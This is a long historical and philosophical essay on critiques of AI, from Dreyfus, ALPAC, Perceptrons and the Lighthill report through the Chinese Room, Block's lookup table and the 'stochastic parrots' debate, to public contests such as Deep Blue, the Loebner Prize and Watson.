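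The program had beaten a weak player. Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus wasn't particularly good, according to the blog CASTAC, and the Chessprogramming wiki quotes Simon's description of the game as "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Chess for All Ages (2017) found in old rating lists that MacHack's provisional tournament ratings that year were 1338 and then 1493, while experts start at 2000. Still, no program Dreyfus had described two years earlier could play at even this amateur level. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits the improvement partly to fifty heuristics that captured Greenblatt's own knowledge of the game. A skeptic could object that the insight was again the programmer's. That objection concerns method, though, and Dreyfus had also claimed that digital computers were near their limit, which was far from true in chess.

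Some admirers of Dreyfus now consider him vindicated. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes this revival with some irritation. Dreyfus was right that moderate extrapolation from the programs of 1958 would not lead to ordinary language or perception, but wrong that digital computers couldn't achieve them. Language models, which run on digital computers, now easily interpret the sentence about the box in the pen. He had noticed that people use language without following explicit rules, and inferred that a machine built on explicit operations couldn't use it. But a computer can follow explicit rules for adjusting and running a network whose behavior nobody has written down as rules.

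### ALPAC on machine translation

In 1964 the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) set up to advise them on machine translation. The committee was not entirely independent of the critics, since one member, Anthony Oettinger, was a former translation researcher whose pessimism Dreyfus had quoted at length.

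ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing. The committee wrote that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and correcting it took slightly longer than translating from scratch. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

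The committee printed samples from four systems. In an article on space biology, one system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another translated a single word as "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. Both are examples of the ambiguity problem Bar-Hillel had described, and they support the claim about method, since the systems matched words without using the subject of the passage to choose between meanings. Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day. He had also written that it would require a machine that could "understand" the text, and that he meant the word literally.

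Much of ALPAC's case was economic. The committee found more translators than work for them, and the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for a human contractor. These were good reasons not to buy a machine, but they were little evidence of whether machines could translate.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, also points out an unfair comparison. The committee remarked that a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM had produced more readable English than the newer systems. The demonstration used a small set of sentences that its builders had chosen for it, while the newer systems worked on text they had not been prepared for. But the committee used the comparison to warn that the early results had been deceptive, and the unfairness supports that warning, because success on selected sentences had given researchers almost no evidence of how well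 a system would handle other text.

ALPAC still wanted the government to fund computational linguistics as a science. Its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year, in response to a fear that the report, read on its own, might end support for that research as well as for machine translation. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about 20 years. By 1967 only a few American institutions still had projects, according to Nelson (1967). Hutchins adds that people exaggerate the report's effect, because several projects, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding before it appeared, and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. He thinks ALPAC was right that the translations were poor, but that it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies and ignored demand in the rest of the world.

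### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

The next influential criticism came from within AI and targeted a rival method. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. He expected such devices to eventually form concepts and translate languages, as quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018). According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, symbolic AI researchers used logic and took problem solving as their model of intelligence, while Rosenblatt's camp used statistics and took learning as its model.

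A simple perceptron has a set of fixed detectors, each of which responds to part of an image. One output unit produces a "yes" if the weighted total of their signals exceeds a threshold, and training adjusts the weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can't compute some things, however long it trains.

The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

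- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second on, the answer must be "yes", so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, the answer must be "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

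XOR is the smallest case of a more general result. To tell whether an image has an odd number of black squares, a perceptron needs at least one detector that looks at every square, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of evidence. Minsky and Papert also showed that detectors with a limited view can't generally tell whether a figure is in one piece.

The proofs are correct, but they apply to machines with a single layer of learned weights. Adding a layer solves XOR. One unit in the middle detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers were possible. They judged that such an extension would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuition that needed research, not as a theorem.

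Many people nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the "official" reading, that neural networks were a dead end, to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters were gaining control of funding and authority in the field and had an interest in the legitimacy of their approach. Interpretations varied considerably among researchers closer to the work. Olazaran notes that the official history was rewritten when neural networks returned in the late 1980s.

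Papert later complained, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history had given him a role in "a romantic story" with the air of a fairy tale. But people who misread his theorem treated the failure of one procedure as the failure of all of them, the same mistake he had accused Dreyfus of making a year before the theorem was published.

### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's answer

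Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning practical machines for jobs such as reading print or guiding missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, consisted mostly of building robots and general problem-solving programs. Lighthill thought A and C were worthwhile despite their disappointing results. He saw little value in B, the category closest to what most people meant by AI.

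Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying out sequences of steps, the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With 30 possible moves per turn, Papert's estimate for chess, there are 900 sequences after two turns and 729 million after six. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be impractical on a slightly larger one. Lighthill argued that programs escaped the explosion only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, which would make success in one area a poor guide to success in another. This claim about scope is more precise than the comparison with climbing a tree because it explains why progress stops.

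McCarthy answered in a 1974 review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He objected that the three categories left out the subject as he understood it, the study of problem-solving processes apart from their applications and from how brains carry them out. Lighthill had defined the field as a bridge, so it was bound to look pointless if neither side needed one. McCarthy also said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that heuristics were meant to deal with it.

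The first objection is a good one. The second shows only that researchers knew about the problem, and by 1973 their heuristics had not solved it outside narrow areas. Lighthill was right about general-purpose search, but he assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge that keeps a search manageable. Later work showed that programs can learn much of it from data.

McCarthy also criticized AI research in the same review. He wrote that much of it had the "look ma, no hands" disease: someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper saying so, without identifying the mechanism that made it possible.

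The Council reduced its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Chauvet traces the first "AI winter", a period of scarce funding and low expectations, to Lighthill's review. Large-scale public funding returned to Britain in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers.

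## Thought experiments about behavior and understanding

The critics of the 1960s and early 1970s judged programs that mostly fell short. Around 1980 two American philosophers, John Searle and Ned Block, asked what would follow if a program could converse as well as a person. Both argued that it might still have no mind. If they are right, behavior alone cannot prove that a machine is intelligent.

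### The Chinese Room

Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because its programmers had given it a description, called a script, of what usually happens in restaurants. Weizenbaum had called this kind of inference the crucial test of understanding, and some researchers said the program literally understood the stories.

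Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined running by hand a program that answers questions about stories. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, by shape alone, and passes other symbols out of the room. He doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant script, a story and a list of questions, or that people outside read his symbols as answers. Searle supposed that the rules were so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that its understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

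Before Searle, others had imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a chess program that Turing wrote in the 1940s for a person to carry out on paper without knowing chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours, and the next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In his own version, Searle put himself in the machine's place, where he could report what he did and did not understand.

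Searle later stated the general argument in three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by shape (syntax). The second is that minds have meaningful contents (semantics). The third is that syntax alone is not enough for semantics. He concluded that a program alone is not enough for a mind. The Chinese Room is meant to support the third premise.

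Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He also thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think. He set no limit on what programs could do. His argument is only about whether they understand, so accepting it gives a skeptic no reason to expect AI to be narrow or weak.

### Who is supposed to understand?

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system. The whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as an English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

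The philosopher David Cole found a weakness in this answer. Suppose people ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what he had for breakfast. The replies would not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and his beliefs and memories would not influence them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, with a personality that comes from the program. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore no evidence about whether that other mind exists, even if both minds are in the same head. Minsky had suggested a similar reply in 1980.

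Cole's reply shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand". It doesn't prove that anything does understand, and Searle was right to complain that defenders of the system often just assumed that something did. But Searle had set out to prove that there was no understanding, so he had the burden of proof.

Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle said this would only give him more symbols to process, since he wouldn't know that some of them came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a word and the world, and that Searle's example doesn't show that every kind would fail.

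A third group of critics imagined a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining that he replaced the neurons with water pipes, which he opened and closed according to the rules. He said that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thought the simulation would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce meaning. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing your neurons with chips that responded in exactly the same way. On Searle's view, you would keep talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it, and no listener could tell when. Searle never identified the causal powers that the chips would lack, so it is hard to know what evidence could show that a machine had them.

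Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned the intuition. They imagined a man in a dark room who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because the frequency of the waves from his magnet is far too low for him to see them. In the same way, a person working through a program by hand may be a poor judge of what the program does at full size and speed. The comparison shows that the intuition could be mistaken. But physicists have a theory that explains why the magnet produces no visible light, and nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

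### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. Its counterexample is a machine that only retrieves stored sentences. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team listing, for the machine to use, all of those in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

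The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every conversation on the list that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could pass any test of the length the team had prepared for.

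Block argued that his machine exhibits only its programmers' intelligence, but that this isn't true of every program. If his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. But if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents helped produce it. Block compared his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People may admire the man's brilliant chess until they learn how he does it.

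This is a much better use of explanation than Weizenbaum's remark that programs lose their magic once explained. Block objects that the machine's particular method leaves all the thinking to somebody else. If he is right, the claim about method can be true even of a machine whose conversation is faultless. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible flaw in its behavior is that it can't discuss news that broke after its table was written. Block answered that the team could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years.

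### How large the table would be

Consider a conversation of 500 words, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for the first word, 10,000 × 10,000 for the first two, and so on:

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each could store a trillion conversations, together they would hold 10⁹², a negligible fraction of the list.

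The table would be too large to build even without the gibberish that makes up most of the sequences. If only ten words made sense at each point, 10⁵⁰⁰ conversations would remain. The team could shrink the table further by writing only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so that the table branches only on the judge's words. If the judge types half of the words, the table would still need 10²⁵⁰ entries.

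Block knew about this problem. He considered an estimate that an hour's test would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each sentence, and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. That reply is fair when the target is a definition, because a single imaginable counterexample can refute one. But it means the table gives no reason to suspect any machine that engineers could build. Block also suggested a more practical design, with a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks. He thought it might do as well as most people, because people in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble.

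### Two books for addition

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, used the size of the table to argue against Searle. He replaced Chinese with addition, which is easier to analyze. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. He uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and the rest to choose the smaller divisions. The last division always contains the correct sum, which he copies out.

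Levesque agreed with Searle that this person isn't adding. But each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Book B would fit in a pamphlet. It contains a 100-entry table of the sums of any two digits and instructions for using it. The person starts with the rightmost column and adds its twenty digits one at a time, using the table. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and repeats the process. Levesque argued that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even someone who has never heard of addition.

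Book B differs in more than the size of its table. Levesque also imagined a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. It would need 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. Someone who uses it once to find the sum of two such numbers is only looking up the answer. But using it repeatedly to add a list of twenty, while keeping track of carries, is adding in base ten billion instead of base ten. The user breaks the problem into parts, looks them up and combines the results, and with small changes the procedure would work for lists of any length.

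Searle had assumed that he could memorize the rules for Chinese without learning Chinese. Levesque answered that this depends on the rules. A person could memorize Book A without learning to add, but Book A can't exist. A person who memorizes Book B does learn to add. Since no trick could produce the sums, and conversation is far more complicated than addition, Levesque thought it "ludicrous" to suppose that a trick could produce conversation.

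The computer scientist Stuart Shieber estimated in 2007 how much information anyone could physically store, and Levesque reports that the estimate was far below what Book A requires. Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, pointed out in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a finite table could pass a test of fixed length, so a skeptic can't say that no program could pass one. The serious questions are how large a program has to be and how long it has to run.

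A system of feasible size can't store a separate response to each of so many inputs. To respond well to all of them, it must compress the responses by reusing the same parts for different inputs, as Book B does with its 100 sums. An LLM with 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers) is too small to be Block's table.

### What the argument from size leaves open

The argument from size refutes one version of the claim about method, that a program which converses well on any subject is only looking up stored answers. It does not rule out other tricks. ELIZA, for example, compressed its inputs drastically by ignoring most of what people typed. The argument works only for a system whose replies are good over a huge range of inputs, and testers can check only a few of those inputs.

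A few randomly chosen addition problems are enough to expose a program that only looks up answers, because even a table with 10²⁰ of Book A's entries would almost never include them. But people don't choose their questions at random, and many ask the same things in similar words. A program might therefore do well with stored answers to common questions and some shortcuts for the rest. Levesque evidently thought this was a real danger, because in a 2013 lecture he called for questions that cheap tricks could not answer.

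The argument also barely affects the claim about understanding. Levesque conceded that the person with Book B may not realize he is adding numbers. He could follow the instructions just as well if the book used unfamiliar symbols instead of digits. Levesque would say that the man still knows how to add. Searle could say that this is the Chinese Room again, since the man gives correct answers without knowing what the symbols stand for. They would agree about everything the man does, but not about whether to call it understanding.

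Block also imagined a computer that doesn't need an enormous table, because it works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation needs more time but not a vastly larger machine. Block thought this computer wasn't intelligent either, though he admitted that the case was arguable. Someone who disagrees can reasonably answer that it reproduces every process that makes you intelligent. Thought experiments don't help much here, because people's intuitions about the example differ as much as their theories do.

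### The octopus

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because a program that could converse like a person was so far off as to be science fiction. That objection is out of date. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by roboticists at Brown University, grants that LLMs have by many measures passed Turing's test but argues that something profound is missing. The Nonzero newsletter's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further and calls Searle's argument "fatally undermined" by LLMs. But fluency alone can't undermine the argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the man in the room produces perfect Chinese.

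Asking a chatbot whether it understands language does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words and later that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contained both kinds of statement, and developers also train chatbots in how to describe themselves.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller designed a thought experiment about language models in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

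Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't connect the word "bear" with bears or "stick" with sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller defined "form" as the observable marks and sounds of a language, and "meaning" as the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because its data contain only one side of the relation.

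Unlike the Chinese Room, the octopus story includes a prediction about behavior. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early LLM, and got useless advice. Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, but they have learned from a great deal of writing about bears, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. Anyone who explains the chatbots' success this way accepts that enough form can produce the right advice, which leaves only the argument about understanding.

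### Parrots, brains and maps

The following year Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which was largely about the costs and harms of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper's best-known passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in full in Rapaport 2025, *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*).

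Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in a 2022 tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Rapaport argues more carefully that a human brain only fires neurons, and that this description doesn't mention meaning either, yet almost everyone agrees that the firing somehow produces meaning. Minsky gave much the same answer to people who looked inside a computer and found only electric currents. This argument gives no positive reason to think that LLMs understand.

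Distributional semantics may supply one. This approach to studying meaning starts from the observation that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Coffee" and "tea", for example, both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink". A program can record each word's neighbors as a list of numbers, and words with similar lists usually turn out to be related. Supporters infer that form carries a good deal of meaning. Rapaport still classifies all this as syntax, because it concerns relations among words and not between words and things.

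Someone with a table of distances between cities who couldn't read the cities' names could still draw an accurate map, although it might be rotated or mirrored. They wouldn't know which dot was Paris, but with a globe they could probably work it out by matching the pattern. Text may similarly contain much of the structure of the world it describes, but not the links between words and actual things. It is also an unreliable guide to that structure because, as Rapaport notes, "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk".

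Many current models learn from more than text. Developers train them on pictures with captions, let them use tools such as a program that runs their code, and adjust them according to whether people liked an answer or whether it was correct. Running code gives a model information about the code itself rather than about how people write. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data connected form to something else, so their argument has much less force against these models. Searle made no such allowance, and he would treat pictures and error messages as more symbols passed under the door.

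### Bender and Denning in 2026

In her 2026 article, Bender headed one section "AI is a parlor trick". She wrote that the LLMs behind chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but are still, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She attributed the rest of the trick to the ELIZA effect, which she explained with linguistic research. People interpret text by using everything they know about the author to work out what he must have been trying to convey, rather than simply extracting a meaning from the words. They do this by reflex even when a machine produced the text, and a chatbot that calls itself "I" encourages them to do so.

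Readers reflexively imagine a mind behind text, which is a good explanation of why fluent text is weak evidence of one. But they also do this with a letter from a friend, who does have a mind, so the reflex can't show that a chatbot has none. To show that, Bender needs the claim that LLMs only manipulate form, which describes a model trained purely on text better than it describes many current models.

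Rapaport lists three statements that can't all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current LLMs pass it, and LLMs are stochastic parrots that don't think. Searle would deny that passing the test is enough for thinking, and many proponents of LLMs deny that the models are stochastic parrots. The computer scientist Peter Denning denies that LLMs can pass the test.

Denning, who wrote *Turing's Mistake* (Routledge), argues that what people say depends on a context of shared assumptions. Those assumptions come from earlier conversations, which had contexts of their own, and so on without end. Conversation also depends on culture, including values, moods and power relations, which he regards as knowledge people have through their bodies. He concludes that larger networks will not acquire this knowledge and that LLMs will never converse indistinguishably from a person.

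People learn their culture from a finite number of conversations, so the endless chain of contexts can't be the obstacle. Denning's point about bodies is stronger. If some of what people know never gets into text, pictures or any other training data, a model might lack it no matter how large it became. A judge could test this by looking for questions that people with ordinary experience answer easily and LLMs do not.

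## Public contests: chess, chatbots, Jeopardy! and Go

Judges can test Denning's prediction that no LLM will ever converse like a person. People have held such tests in public since the 1990s, in conversation and in games. A win is most informative when someone has said beforehand what it would show.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He suggested that a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that this seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

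IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. It chose its moves by looking ahead. Suppose one move allows replies worth +3 or −5 to the machine, and another allows replies worth +1 or 0. The opponent will presumably choose the reply that is worst for the machine, so the machine compares −5 with 0 and plays the second move. In three minutes Deep Blue could apply this rule to all sequences of about 12 moves, counting both players' moves, and it followed forcing sequences much further. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that its 480 chess chips examined close to 200 million positions a second when play was quiet, and 126 million on average in the match's longer searches. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second.

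Deep Blue's strength came only partly from its speed. Its chips assigned values to positions using a formula with over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. After the 1996 defeat, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the formula. Dreyfus's old complaint applies here, since people had supplied the chess knowledge.

Kasparov, an expert on chess but not on the machine, thought he saw more than calculation in some of its moves. In the first game of 1996 it offered him a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move" in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. According to the magazine Distillations, another move that he took for human intelligence was random and the result of a bug. The program had failed to find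 the best move, and a safeguard made it play something.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after the 1996 match, in which Deep Blue won only one game. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in a story The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

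In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an airplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared playing well to flying and thinking to flapping, whereas McDermott compared thinking to flying and the human way of thinking to flapping. The comparison can't settle whether Deep Blue thinks, because each man assumed his answer when he chose what flying stood for.

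McDermott also answered commentators who said that Deep Blue searched "blindly". He argued, much as Minsky had, that intelligence must have unintelligent parts. A grandmaster may unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others he has studied, and we call the result insight because he can't observe the process. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see how laborious they were. McDermott therefore didn't think that Deep Blue's search method ruled out intelligence, but he agreed that its abilities were narrow. He called it "a little bit" intelligent because it contained a great deal of knowledge about chess but couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

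McCarthy objected to the method. In *AI as Sport* (1997) he took up a Russian mathematician's remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Human players consider only promising moves, reject a move because a similar one has failed, and analyze parts of the board separately. Programmers had given up the first two methods because computing power won more games, and they had never got programs to do the third well. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs like Deep Blue could not search deeply. He also said that champions' chess needed far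 less computation than Deep Blue used. He was right about that, since by 2018, as Kasparov noted, a phone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

Hofstadter changed his standard when he stopped counting chess as a sign of thought, but the way Deep Blue won justified the change. Davis pointed out that the program couldn't explain what checkmate is or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Its win showed that champion-level chess doesn't require such knowledge.

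But a failed prediction should also make its author less sure of similar ones. Hofstadter said in the same interview that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul. He had once grouped chess with them, and he was wrong because he hadn't imagined another way to play it well. He could have been making the same mistake about music. His later alarm about AI suggests that he came to think so.

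### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize contest began in 1991, when its organizers said they were confident a program would pass the Turing test within 10 to 20 years. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber was a referee. The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum, knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so it limited each conversation to one topic chosen by the entrant and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

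Ten judges with no special knowledge of computers typed to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. On average, both people ranked above every program. Still, five judges placed the best program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side. Three mistook one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She was answering questions about Shakespeare, and at least one of the three thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

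Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation". When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, the program printed a stock line about the weather and repeated one of the judge's sentences with the pronouns changed, as ELIZA would have done. On any other topic this would have looked like a malfunction, but here it could pass for whimsy. Shieber compared this strategy to that of PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists couldn't tell its transcripts from those of real patients, whose answers also often failed to fit the question. Weizenbaum responded to PARRY with a mock program that simulated a patient who never answers and, he noted, would run on a typewriter.

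After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then repeating questions. The contest clearly supports the claim about method, because its rules forbade both of these tests, which would have revealed the trick.

However, the Loebner contest was poor evidence about AI as a whole, because researchers working on the harder problems had mostly not entered it. One organizer still concluded from it that the field had made little progress in 25 years. Shieber replied with a story about a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492. In the story, the first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the head of the committee announces that flight has not advanced. Weintraub won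 the Loebner contest again in 1992 and, according to Gonçalves, the third contest too.

Minsky urged Loebner to end the prize and offered cash to anyone who could persuade him to, according to Salon (2003). Techdirt's *Artificial Stupidity* (2003) gives the sum as $100. Loebner had said he would end the contest once a program won the grand prize. He reasoned that Minsky would then owe the winner $100, and announced Minsky as a co-sponsor.

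### Jeopardy!

IBM's next contest was the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which players race to press a buzzer and lose money for wrong answers. The clues cover any subject and are full of wordplay. IBM's engineers expected a win to prove less than Hofstadter had expected in 1979. They wanted to show that a computer could answer questions on any subject and judge how likely it was to be right. In February 2011 their program, Watson, beat two of the show's greatest champions, winning $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600.

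Watson combined the results of more than a hundred techniques for finding and scoring possible answers. In 2010, David Ferrucci, who led the project, and his colleagues gave the example of the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on September 8, 1974" in its stored documents, which makes both men candidates. One scorer counts the words that the clue and the sentence share, and rates Ford and Nixon about equally. Another compares the grammar and scores Nixon higher, because "he" in the clue is the person who was pardoned and Nixon is the object of "pardoned" in the sentence. A statistical model trained on old clues then combines all the scores into one confidence value for each candidate. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in its best answer was above a threshold.

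No single scorer comes close to understanding the clue. The design resembles Minsky's idea of a large collection of tricks, and it did much better than the few hundred tricks in Bobrow's algebra program. But Watson made mistakes that no champion would. It answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", though it had bet only $947. It also repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because the engineers had not supplied it with the other players' answers.

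Searle wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Watson did not understand the questions or its answers, and did not know that it had won. This was his Chinese Room argument again, and the contest had no bearing on it, because it would have applied equally if Watson had lost. IBM could have enabled Watson to say who won by adding a news report of the match to its documents, but that would not have changed Searle's mind.

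The scores are also a doubtful measure of Watson's knowledge, because it could press the buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of such contests, notes that people still argue about whether the contests are fair, and that researchers and others tend to exaggerate the results.

### Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. There are up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that a Go program would therefore have to select promising moves, and that dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary". That summer Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, predicted in the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. The reporter, George Johnson, added that such a win would be a sign that AI was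 becoming as good as real intelligence.

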